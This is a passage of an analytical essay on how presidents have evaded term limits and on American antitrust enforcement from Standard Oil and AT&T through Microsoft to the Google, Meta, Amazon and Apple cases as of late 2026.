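Vladimir Putin used a proxy to get around the Russian constitution's ban on more than two consecutive terms. In 2008 he became prime minister and his associate Dmitry Medvedev became president. Putin remained the more powerful of the two and returned to the presidency in 2012. In 2020 he reset his term count to zero through constitutional amendments that could keep him in office until 2036.

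Nearly every outgoing president has a preferred successor, so it is hard to say when supporting one becomes evasion of term limits. Versteeg and colleagues count only cases where people widely believed the successor would be easy to control, for instance because he was inexperienced or a close relative. President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya chose Uhuru Kenyatta in 2002 because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party, whom he had passed over, joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost.

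Delaying an election usually gains a president only a year or two and requires a credible crisis. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola gained ten years. His term should have ended in 2002, the year a long civil war finished, but he kept postponing the vote, saying the country was not ready. By the time he faced voters in 2012, a new constitution had reset his term count.

### Why courts mostly helped the president

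Legal scholars had put considerable hope in courts to enforce term limits, largely because of Colombia. In 2010, its Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that President Uribe wanted on letting him run for a third term, and he left office, although some reports put his approval at 90 per cent. Seven of the nine judges found procedural faults, and five also held that a third term would change the constitution so deeply that only a constitutional assembly could allow it.

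Elsewhere, courts more often helped the president. Versteeg and colleagues find that judges played some part in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Judges approved resets in five of the eight cases where a president relied on one, and in several countries they removed the limit by interpretation alone.

In Nicaragua, President Daniel Ortega argued in 2009 that the limit on his terms violated his right to equality. The supreme court agreed, reasoning that constitutional values outrank constitutional rules and that legislators faced no such limit. It also said that barring Ortega would amount to his "political death". Bolivia's court went further in 2017. Four articles of the constitution limited terms, but the judges decided that its drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and had accepted limits only as a compromise. Voters had rejected a fourth term for Morales in a referendum the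 year before.

These arguments are weak, but they only had to persuade a court, which is much easier for a president to capture than the bodies that amend a constitution. An amendment needs the support of hundreds of legislators and often millions of voters, whereas a court may have only five or nine members. In Bolivia, citizens elected the judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of a legislature that Morales's party dominated. In Burundi, the vice president of the constitutional court fled the country in 2015, citing death threats, shortly before the court allowed Pierre Nkurunziza a third term. When Niger's court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, he dismissed the judges and appointed others.

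Still, Versteeg and colleagues go too far in calling Colombia's court the only one ever to halt an attempt to evade term limits, since their own cases include two more. In 2011 Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom of Guatemala because the constitution barred a president's close relatives from succeeding him. Guatemala's highest courts treated the divorce as a ploy and kept her off the ballot. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal though it sits outside the country, upheld Guyana's limit after a local court had struck it down.

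Guyana's example suggests that term limits are more likely to survive when the president can't influence the judges. Courts in Honduras, Nicaragua and Bolivia had relied on the American Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a right to take part in politics, in rulings that let presidents run again. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets that treaty, advised that it contains no right to indefinite re-election. The opinion removed the best legal argument for such rulings, though a court under the president's control could still look for another.

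### What made attempts fail

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed. Versteeg and colleagues attribute twelve failures to popular resistance, two to the president's own party and one, in Colombia, to a court.

Powerful presidents can easily misjudge their popularity, because citizens who fear the government hide what they think. A proposal to lift a term limit then gives scattered opponents a common cause and a date to act on it. In Burkina Faso, tens of thousands protested in 2014 against another term for Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. Protesters burned down the parliament building, and the army forced him out. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to part of Congress after the Senate approved presidential re-election. President Horacio Cartes then announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not seek re-election.

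"Popular resistance" can cover many kinds of people, as Malawi shows. Muluzi bribed politicians, banned some public gatherings and used his party's youth militia to frighten people. In July 2002 his bill to abolish the limit fell three votes short, after eight members of his own party had campaigned against it. He proposed a second bill, for one extra term, but by then his opponents included churches, students, foreign donors, and businessmen who hoped a new president would give them government contracts. The second bill died in committee.

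Protests were important in Malawi, but the first bill failed in parliament by three votes, and more than three members of the ruling party had rebelled. In Burkina Faso, too, prominent allies of Compaoré had left him months before the largest protests, and soldiers completed his removal. Protest may work mainly by convincing a president's allies that he is going to lose. If so, whether a term limit holds depends on whether anyone close to the president has something to gain from his departure.

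### El Salvador, Chad and Togo

Events since 2018 mostly fit the same pattern. In 2021 El Salvador's legislature, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, although several articles of the constitution forbade it. He won easily in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

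Chad followed in October 2025, removing its limit and extending terms from five years to seven. Its president, Mahamat Idriss Déby, had taken power with the army's support in 2021, after his father died.

Togo is a very clear case of substitution, because President Faure Gnassingbé kept power without removing the presidential term limit. In 2024 the National Assembly adopted a parliamentary constitution that made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave the real power to a new post, president of the Council of Ministers. The new post has no term limit, and the public does not vote on who holds it. Gnassingbé took it in 2025.

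*Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report by Grothe and Vaughan for the research group Freedom House, counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such changes. Its data run to July 2026. More than 85 per cent of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free.

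The figure of 36 is not comparable with the 60 attempts because it covers only leaders in office now, including some who changed the rules twenty years ago, and leaves out everyone who failed or has since lost power. Freedom House also seems to define evasion more loosely. It names Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea among the leaders who owe their long rule largely to term-limit evasion, whereas Versteeg and colleagues excluded Eritrea because its constitution never took effect.

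Some of the presidents who overstayed soon lost power. Alpha Condé of Guinea won a third term in 2020 under a new constitution, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. Morales ran for a fourth term in 2019, but resigned and left Bolivia after weeks of protests over the result and after the head of the army called on him to go. When presidents block the legal ways of replacing them, illegal ways become more attractive, and the public often suffers. In Burundi, security forces killed dozens of people during the 2015 protests.

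### Where African limits have held

Seven of the eleven longest-serving leaders on the Freedom House list rule African countries, but term limits have worked in much of the continent. In Tanzania, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, Benjamin Mkapa and Jakaya Kikwete each left after two terms. Chiluba in Zambia and Muluzi in Malawi gave up their attempts at a third term. In Nigeria, members of Olusegun Obasanjo's own party helped defeat his third-term attempt.

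Ghana provides rare direct evidence that a term limit can deter a president from trying to stay in power. Jerry Rawlings, who had first taken power in a coup, left office in 2001 and later admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew he would fail. Most presidents who leave on time make no such admission, so it is unclear whether the limit made them leave. Versteeg and colleagues do not estimate how many departures the limits cause.

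Two presidents of Senegal have tested its term limit. In 2012 the Constitutional Council cleared Wade to run, but he lost to Sall, who had promised to respect term limits. Sall reached the end of his second term in 2024 and tried to postpone the election. The Council refused to allow the delay, and voters chose his successor that March. Its two decisions suggest that a court's record is not a reliable guide to what it will do next.

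### The United States in late 2026

Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 and 2024, so the Twenty-Second Amendment bars his election in 2028. He has mostly acknowledged this while enjoying speculation about another run. In July 2026 he wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner for White House correspondents. In August he called the law against a third term "very strong", according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). Rediff's *I'd love to run for 3rd term but* (2026) reports that he would like to run again but accepts that the amendment prevents it. Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'* reports that he repeated this on a podcast before the November midterm elections.

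At a rally in Iowa on 22 October, Trump told the crowd that he had "the right to run again" because he had won three elections, although he lost in 2020. But he then conceded that the Twenty-Second Amendment was "quite concise" and left little "wiggle room", according to von Lehe (2026), in *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*. Even if he had won three times, the amendment bars anyone elected president twice from being elected again.

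A president can still benefit from leaving open whether he will run again, even if he never intends to, because politicians pay less attention to a president who is certain to leave. A professor quoted by Roll Call said that Franklin Roosevelt's hedging in 1940 kept other Democrats "frozen".

Changing the Twenty-Second Amendment would require the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In January 2025 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, proposed a version that would allow a third term, except for anyone who had won two in a row. It would let Donald Trump run again but not Barack Obama. The proposal has not advanced in Congress.

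The Twenty-second Amendment restricts who may be *elected* president but does not mention other ways of reaching the office. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested that two allies could swap the presidency and vice presidency, which might keep one of them in power for up to sixteen years. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from being vice president, but lawyers disagree about whether a two-term president is "ineligible" or only barred from being elected again. No court has ruled on the question. Such a swap would also need a loyal partner, a willing party and a friendly Supreme Court.

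### Should a president be able to come back?

Dixon and Landau think the American limit is a poor model for other countries. A president facing a lifetime ban has an "end game" problem, because if he obeys he is certain to lose power and gains only a somewhat better reputation. They would ban only consecutive terms, so that a president must leave but may run again later. Hamilton raised the same problem in 1788, warning that an ambitious man would be very reluctant to give up the presidency forever and might turn the voters against the rule. But he opposed temporary bans as well.

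Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose a president values another term at 90, a failed attempt to stay in office at -60, and a quiet retirement at 20. If he has a two-in-three chance of success, trying to stay is worth 40 to him (60 minus 20), so he tries. Now suppose he can run again after one term away, and he values a later return at 60 and puts his chance of winning at one in two. Leaving is now worth 50 (20 plus 30), which is more than 40, so he leaves.

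Dixon and Landau add that even a short absence from office weakens a president. When he runs again, he no longer controls the state's money and media, and others in his party have had time to build their own reputations.

One objection to letting presidents return after a break is that they could rule through a proxy in the meantime, as Putin did. Díaz had done much the same in the 1880s, and after returning to office both men had the constitution changed so that they could stay. Dixon and Landau recognise this problem of "shadow presidents" and suggest barring a president's relatives and close associates from the office, and offering former presidents attractive non-partisan roles.

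Proxies are often unreliable, which weakens the objection. Four of the six attempts to install a loyal successor failed, and even successors who win often turn on their patrons. In Malawi, Muluzi picked Bingu wa Mutharika to succeed him, but Mutharika soon left Muluzi's party to form his own. In Zambia, Chiluba's chosen successor, Levy Mwanawasa, had Chiluba prosecuted for corruption.

But these betrayals also weaken the case for a temporary ban. The right to run again will not much reassure a president who expects to face trial after he leaves. If the risk of prison makes retirement in the example above worth minus 20, leaving is worth only 10, and he will again try to stay. The promise of a return works best on presidents who have little to fear from being out of power, who are probably not the most dangerous ones.

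In 2008 Brazil, like Russia, allowed presidents two consecutive terms and let them run again after a break. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was extremely popular, and his supporters proposed an amendment to give him a third term. He refused, left at the end of 2010 and won the presidency again in 2022. He, too, had chosen a successor with no experience of elected office, Dilma Rousseff, but she governed in her own right. In Chile, Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera each left after one term and later returned to office.

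Brazil and Chile had independent courts and strong rival parties, and Russia did not, which probably mattered more than how the limit was worded. A temporary ban seems sensible for a country with competitive elections and a popular president who might otherwise fight to stay. Where the president already controls the courts and the party, it mostly lets him wait out the ban while appearing to respect the limit. Testing this would require comparing how often presidents obeyed each kind of ban in countries with similar institutions, which is not possible with a handful of famous cases.

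### The objection from democracy

A term limit stops voters from choosing someone they may want. Hamilton thought it perverse to forbid people to keep a leader who had earned their confidence. The objection is strongest in cases such as Uribe's, where a court blocked a referendum on whether a very popular president could run for a third term.

Defenders of term limits reply that an election with a long-serving president on the ballot may not reflect what voters want. He is better known than his rivals, and he has had years to appoint officials, reward supporters and put pressure on the press. Dixon and Landau note that about 97 per cent of US House members who sought re-election in 2016 won. That figure overstates the advantage of holding office, since good politicians tend to win repeatedly and many districts are safe for one party. But the advantage is likely to be much greater in a country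 where the president controls the broadcasters and the police.

Voters also often support term limits. Malawians favoured them by a wide margin in a survey during Muluzi's campaign, and Bolivians voted to keep theirs in 2016, though the president and his judges overrode that vote.

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins take a middle position, treating a limit as a default that a society can set aside if support is broad enough. This answers the democratic objection quite well in principle, since a supermajority can still keep a leader it wants. But the president whose future is at stake usually has a lot of influence over how that support is measured. Dixon and Landau discuss one remedy, which is to let a country change its limit at any time, but only for future presidents. Voters could then decide that two terms are too few without also deciding whether the current president should stay.

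## Antitrust from the Sherman Act to the Google cases

The owner of a large company faces no term limit and can keep control for life, then leave it to his children. In a Senate speech on 21 March 1890, printed in the Congressional Record, John Sherman of Ohio called one man's control of an industry "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government". He argued that Americans would not accept a king in politics, so they should not accept one over the production, transport and sale of necessities.

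Sherman was attacking the trusts, in which the owners of competing companies handed their shares to a few trustees, who ran the companies as one business. His examples included Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. Under pressure from Standard, a railway had charged 10 cents a barrel to carry Standard's oil and 35 cents a barrel to carry oil for George Rice, an independent refiner. The railway then passed 25 of Rice's 35 cents to Standard.

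He also read out a Michigan judgment about the Diamond Match Company, which had absorbed or bought 31 match manufacturers, nearly all there were, and closed all but about 13. One judge rejected the defence that matches had become cheaper, reasoning that the company could raise the price whenever it liked.

Sherman had a personal reason to choose that case. Russell Alger, a politician with ties to Diamond Match, had been his rival for the Republican presidential nomination in 1888. *Revenge*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that Sherman kept mentioning Alger to hurt his chances in 1892, and that the act served private interests rather than the public. The first claim is plausible, but the second needs more support, because one senator's grudge does not explain why almost all of Congress voted for the bill.

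### Why size alone is lawful

Other senators, mainly George Hoar and George Edmunds, rewrote Sherman's bill before it passed that July. According to the encyclopedia article *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, the act bans contracts, trusts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and makes it a crime to monopolize a trade or try to. The verb "monopolize" proved very important. Hoar told the Senate that a man who won all the business in his trade purely by being better at it would not be breaking the law.

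Courts have mostly kept to that view. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, which made about half the country's steel, and held that size alone was not an offence. Under the test used since 1966, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by improper means rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. In 2024 a judge found that Google met both conditions, writing that "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly" (quoted in Department of Justice, 2025).

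American antitrust law is only partly a cap on power. Outside merger law, it restrains a company only after a court finds misconduct, so a company can grow enormous by lawful means. Merger law comes closer to a cap. Since 1914 the Clayton Act has let the government block an acquisition that may substantially reduce competition, even if nobody has done anything wrong, but it doesn't limit growth without acquisitions.

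State governments had once capped the capital a company could hold. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice, noted in a 1933 dissent that New York had limited a business corporation's capital to $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. When New Jersey offered easier terms, companies moved their legal homes there, and other states loosened their rules, including these limits, to keep the business.

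In the 1970s Senator Philip Hart proposed a federal law that would have come close to a cap, but Congress never passed it. The law would have presumed monopoly power wherever four or fewer companies had half of a market's sales, or where a company's profits stayed above 15 per cent of its net worth for years. Companies could have defended themselves by showing that their size came from valid patents or was needed for efficiency.

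### Standard Oil

The early Sherman Act was easy to evade. After Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust in 1892, the owners eventually regrouped under a New Jersey holding company that owned shares in all the other Standard companies, and the same men stayed in charge.

The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won in the Supreme Court in May 1911. The court imposed a *structural remedy*, an order that splits a company or makes it sell a business. The holding company had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their stakes in it. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the holding company, so he received about a quarter of its shares in each subsidiary.

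John D. Rockefeller became much richer after the breakup of Standard Oil. In *Titan* (1998), his biographer Ron Chernow puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Investors could now see the separate companies' accounts, and discovered that the old group had been worth far more than they thought. Petrol sales were also soaring as Americans bought cars, so the breakup was not the only cause.

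The breakup was slow to affect competition, since the successors at first kept to their old territories and had the same major shareholders. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent around 1880 to roughly 65 per cent, as new companies grew up around the Texas oilfields. The best evidence that the breakup did some good concerns invention. In *The Prize* (1991), Daniel Yergin describes how William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of crude oil. Executives at the New York headquarters refused him the money to build his stills because they feared the stills might explode. After the breakup, the Indiana directors could decide for themselves, and they had the stills built.

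The Rockefeller family's influence outlasted Standard Oil. In 1929, eighteen years after the breakup, Rockefeller's son forced Robert Stewart out as chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, one of the largest successor companies, over Stewart's part in a bribery scandal. The family held only about 15 per cent of the votes, so the son had to campaign for the support of other shareholders, which his father would hardly have needed to do at the height of his power.

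### Two remedies for AT&T

The government tried two remedies on the telephone company AT&T, also known as the Bell System. In 1949 it sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that kept the company whole but required it to stay out of most other industries and license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without charge. This was a *conduct remedy*, an order that changes how a company behaves.

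A congressional committee later concluded that the government had let AT&T off lightly. It found that Attorney General Herbert Brownell had suggested that the company's chief lawyer look for practices AT&T could give up without real harm to its business. The Defense Department depended on Bell for military research and had also lobbied for the company, which shows how a firm can capture government without bribery when the government needs its work.

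The patent licences nevertheless seem to have prompted new inventions. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) paired Bell's patents with other owners' patents from the same year and field that had previously been cited equally often, then compared how often other companies' later patents cited each group. Inventors usually have to cite the technology they build on, so extra citations to Bell's patents after 1956 suggest that the free licences had this effect. In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell's patents received 17 per cent more of these citations than the comparison group, and that the increase came mostly from young and small companies.

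The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. Inventors could use Bell's transistor patents to make hearing aids or computers, but the main buyer for a new telephone switch was Bell, which bought from its own factory. The licences let others use Bell's inventions for free without weakening its hold on the telephone network. The comparison rests on citations, an imperfect measure of invention, but it is hard to see why that flaw would produce a rise everywhere except in Bell's own industry.

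The government sued AT&T again in 1974. The company agreed to a breakup in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance service, its factories and the Bell Labs research centre. The breakup was meant to put the local networks, which were still monopolies, in the hands of firms with no reason to favour one long-distance company over another.

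AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half in 1994. Prices fell too, but regulators were also cutting the charges that long-distance companies paid to local networks, and economists disagree about how much of the fall came from competition. Local bills rose because long-distance callers had been subsidising them. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer find that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent, and that companies unrelated to Bell produced the increase.

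Together, the two decrees are the best evidence that market structure affects innovation. The 1956 conduct remedy spread inventions everywhere except in Bell's own market, and innovation rose there too after the 1984 breakup. The comparison is limited because technology and regulation changed a good deal in the 28 years between the decrees, and because the 1984 decree also relied on conduct rules, which Judge Harold Greene supervised until Congress replaced them in 1996.

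Most of the pieces of AT&T have since merged. One regional company, Southwestern Bell, bought two of the others and then, in 2005, AT&T itself. It took AT&T's name and in 2006 bought a third regional company. Two more regional companies became Verizon, and the last is now part of Lumen. Eight companies had become three in under thirty years. But today's AT&T competes with cable and mobile networks, so the mergers did not restore the old monopoly. AT&T had no dominant owner who could lose anything in the 1984 breakup, because some three million people held its shares.

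### Microsoft

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft over its treatment of Netscape, a rival web browser. They argued that Microsoft feared programmers would start writing software for browsers rather than for Windows, and that it had used its power over computer makers to prevent this. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson agreed, and on 7 June 2000 he ordered Microsoft split into one company for Windows and another for everything else, including Office.

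Unlike the Standard Oil decree, his order would have required Bill Gates and any other insiders with large stakes to choose one of the two companies, while ordinary shareholders could hold shares in both. It was a rare attempt to restrict the owner's holdings as well as split the business.

The breakup order never took effect. In June 2001 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but threw out the order because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had given reporters secret interviews criticising the company. The new Bush administration dropped the demand for a split and settled that November. Microsoft agreed to let computer makers install rival browsers and to give other companies technical information they needed to work with Windows.

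The Folio (2026), a small online publication, notes that Windows ran on about 92 per cent of desktop computers in 1998 and about 91 per cent in 2007, and concludes that conduct remedies leave monopolies intact. Microsoft's desktop monopoly did survive, but the suit was mainly about what might replace it. Google and other web companies grew in those years without Microsoft blocking their access to users. The settlement may have been part of the reason, or Microsoft may have failed to see the threat. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft lost the market for phone software as a result. He has an obvious interest in blaming the government, but if he is right, the years of litigation restrained Microsoft more than the final order did.

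### Brandeis and Bork

Whether these cases succeeded depends on what antitrust is for. Brandeis, who advised President Woodrow Wilson before joining the Supreme Court, thought that very large companies threatened self-government even if they were efficient. In his view, employees and small traders who depended on a few powerful companies could not act as independent citizens. He wanted the law to keep economic power spread among many people.

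In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued that antitrust had one legitimate goal, which he called consumer welfare, and that judges should ask only whether a practice restricted output. The Supreme Court quoted his phrase approvingly the next year, and his approach has dominated American antitrust since. His definition of consumer welfare was unusual because it included gains to a company's owners. Most courts now look at prices, quality and output for buyers.

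Supporters of both Bork and Brandeis can quote Sherman. His bill covered arrangements that tended "to advance the cost to the consumer", and he praised corporations for making goods cheaper. But he also compared monopolists to kings, and he quoted a judge who doubted that free government could last long where corporations accumulated enormous sums. The judge who refused to accept Diamond Match's lower prices as an excuse objected to the company's power to raise them, a position much closer to Brandeis's than to Bork's.

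Bork had a stronger case against the way courts had applied the law. In 1966 the Supreme Court stopped two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging because small grocers were disappearing, although the combined chain would have had only 7.5 per cent of the city's grocery sales. Laws that Brandeis's followers supported had also let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, partly to protect small shops from discount chains. Those laws, which showed that small firms can lobby very effectively too, raised prices for shoppers, and Congress repealed federal support for them in 1975. Bork thought judges who tried to protect both consumers and small firms had no principled way to choose between them.

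The best modern evidence for Brandeis's fear that economic power would turn into political power comes from *Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti. They matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with lobbying records and found that companies spent considerably more on lobbying after merging. The study measured only spending, so it doesn't show how often the extra lobbying changed a law. But it suggests that a merger can increase a company's efforts to influence government even when it doesn't harm shoppers.

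Brandeis's successors include Lina Khan, whose 2017 article *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* argued that low prices can hide a dangerous concentration of power. From 2021 to January 2025 she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Her agency still had to prove its cases largely in Bork's terms, because those were the ones judges accepted. Those terms do not always favour the company, and Bork himself supported the case against Microsoft while working for Netscape.

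### The cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple

Since 2020 the government has brought five large monopoly cases against four technology companies.

| Case | Filed | Ruling so far | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 2020 | Illegal monopoly (2024), conduct remedies (2025) | Both sides appealing |
| Meta | 2020 | Meta won (2025) | FTC appealing |
| Google advertising technology | 2023 | Illegal monopoly (2025), conduct remedies (2026) | Google appealing |
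| Amazon | 2023 | No ruling on monopoly | Trial set for March 2027 |
| Apple | 2024 | No ruling on monopoly | Awaiting trial |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally shut out rivals by paying Apple, other phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps later the Android phone system. In September 2025 Mehta refused both because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. He wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached", according to the excerpt in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*.

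The judge banned deals that kept partners from offering rival products or tied them to Google for more than a year. Google must also share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, but not its advertising data, according to Digiday's *Google won’t have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*. But he let the company keep paying for default placement because ending the payments could badly hurt the firms that received them, which suggests that sharing profits widely can make a monopolist harder to restrain.

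State enforcers have asked the appeals court in Washington to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they say, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to reverse the whole verdict, arguing that it won by competing on the merits, which the law never forbids (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

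In the Meta case, the FTC wanted to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He held that the agency had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, regardless of its power when it bought the two companies, and that Meta was not one because TikTok and YouTube competed for the same users. The FTC has appealed.

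The second Google case concerns the technology that places advertisements on other companies' websites. A publisher uses a program called an ad server to choose the advertisement for each space. The server takes offers from exchanges, which run auctions among advertisers. Google owns both the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, which keeps about a fifth of what the advertiser pays.

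In a hypothetical auction, an advertiser bids $1.25 through AdX, which keeps 25 cents and offers the publisher $1.00, while a rival exchange offers $1.02. An independent ad server would accept the $1.02. A company that owns both the ad server and AdX has a conflict of interest, because it earns 25 cents if the server picks AdX's $1.00 offer.

Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if those steps did not restore competition, sell the rest of DFP. On 2 September 2026 she rejected all three proposals in a two-page order (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In her full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a forced sale "neither realistic nor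 needed".

The judge ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP with Prebid, a free bidding system that publishers already use, and to send AdX's bids to rival ad servers. Google must also give publishers more data and stop favouring its own products in auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory, noting that the court had accepted ending a monopoly as a proper aim of the law, which Google had denied. That principle may help in later cases, but Google kept every business the department had wanted it to sell.

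Federal enforcers have failed three times in this period to break up a technology company, by Law360's count in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The FTC's case against Amazon goes to trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027, Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing*. The FTC accuses Amazon of, among other things, punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that, three years after the suit began, sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have become worse. The Justice Department says Apple illegally makes it hard for iPhone users to switch to other phones, and that case has no verdict either.

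### Why judges prefer conduct remedies

The law partly explains why courts are reluctant to break up companies. When the appeals court threw out the Microsoft breakup, it said that a breakup required a clearer link between the company's misconduct and its monopoly than an order to change its behaviour did. Such a link is hard to prove. Google, for example, built a very good search engine before it made the illegal deals, and nobody can say how large it would be without those deals.

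A breakup also poses practical difficulties. According to Digiday, Brinkema doubted during the trial that AdX had a credible buyer. Microsoft was an obvious candidate, but the purchase would have needed its own antitrust review. A sale would almost certainly have had to wait until Google's appeals were over, while conduct rules could start at once. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that Brinkema also thought "imminent industry disruptions" might overtake a lengthy breakup. A judge who orders a breakup also takes the blame if the service stops working, and Google told the court that its exchange handled 55 million requests a second.

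Enforcers reply that conduct rules leave the motive in place. In a brief before the trial, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that banning future violations would not protect the public. It wanted to reach the "root of the evil", Google's common ownership of the server, the exchange and the tool that advertisers use. An owner with no stake in AdX would have no reason to cheat. The department also warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too hard to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). In the example above, a supervisor would have to notice a two-cent difference in one auction among millions.

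The history gives each side some support. The 1956 decree shows how a dominant company can obey conduct rules and still keep its main market. The search case also suggests that such rules take more work than they seem to, since Google and the government were still arguing in October 2026 about how to carry out the 2025 order. But a breakup after ten years of litigation may come too late to matter, while Brinkema's order and the 1956 patent licences could begin quickly.

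The judges' argument about speed implies that a company in a fast-moving industry can expect never to face a breakup, even if its guilt is clear, because the market will have changed too much for a breakup to be worthwhile by the time a court can order one. The Google search and Meta cases have each lasted six years. Merger review avoids some of the delay because it happens before the companies combine, but the FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012 and let it through.

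### Prices, jobs and inventions

Economists have found it hard to show that monopoly cases help consumers. Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the main ones, including Standard Oil and AT&T, in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003) and found little evidence that they had lowered prices. By the time a case ended, too much time had usually passed, or something else had already changed the market. In the same journal issue, Jonathan Baker replied that their review overlooked deterrence. Most companies obey the law without being sued, so the cases that reach court are weak evidence of the law's overall effect. He pointed to periods when the government relaxed antitrust rules and cartels raised their prices.

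A larger study has since supported Baker's side. In *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2023), Tania Babina and colleagues collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. For each industry that serves local customers, they compared states where the department had sued with other states. After a lawsuit, employment rose by 5.4 per cent and the number of new businesses by 4.1 per cent. Sales rose less than employment, which suggests companies were producing more and charging less, although the researchers could not observe prices directly.

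Most of those lawsuits accused fairly ordinary companies of price-fixing, so the study is good evidence for policing cartels but weak evidence for breaking up giants. The best results on giants come largely from one company, AT&T, and concern inventions rather than prices.

### What happened to the owners

Antitrust has limited companies more than the people who own them. In 1904 the Supreme Court dissolved Northern Securities, through which the banker J. P. Morgan and the railway owner James J. Hill controlled two competing railways. The company returned the railways' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which left Morgan and Hill in control of both lines. The Court treated John D. Rockefeller the same way when it broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

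A proportional split protects the owners' property and gives small shareholders the same terms as large ones, but it breaks up the company while leaving the owners' fortunes intact. In a forced sale, the owner loses control of the business and receives its price in cash, which he can use to buy something else or spend on politics.

Conduct remedies are milder still. By ABC News's figures, Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained about $1.3 trillion in value, or 45 per cent, in the year after Mehta's ruling, though much of that had nothing to do with the case. Neither Google ruling affected the special shares that give the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a little over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of its shares. If the FTC had won, he might have lost Instagram and WhatsApp, but he would have controlled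 the rest of the company just as firmly.

A few American rules do bind individuals. The Clayton Act bars anyone from being a director of two large competing companies at the same time. This is a true cap, because it applies without proof of harm. In 1961 the Supreme Court ordered the chemical company du Pont to give up its 23 per cent stake in General Motors. The final decree also covered the holding company through which the du Pont family controlled the chemical firm, so that the family could not receive the General Motors shares and keep its influence over the carmaker. Jackson's clause about Gates would have had a similar effect at Microsoft.

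These orders limited a family's or an executive's control over particular companies but did not take their wealth. American officials went further in Japan after the Second World War, where they dissolved the family conglomerates and took the families' shares.

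## Ceilings on land and income in the twentieth century

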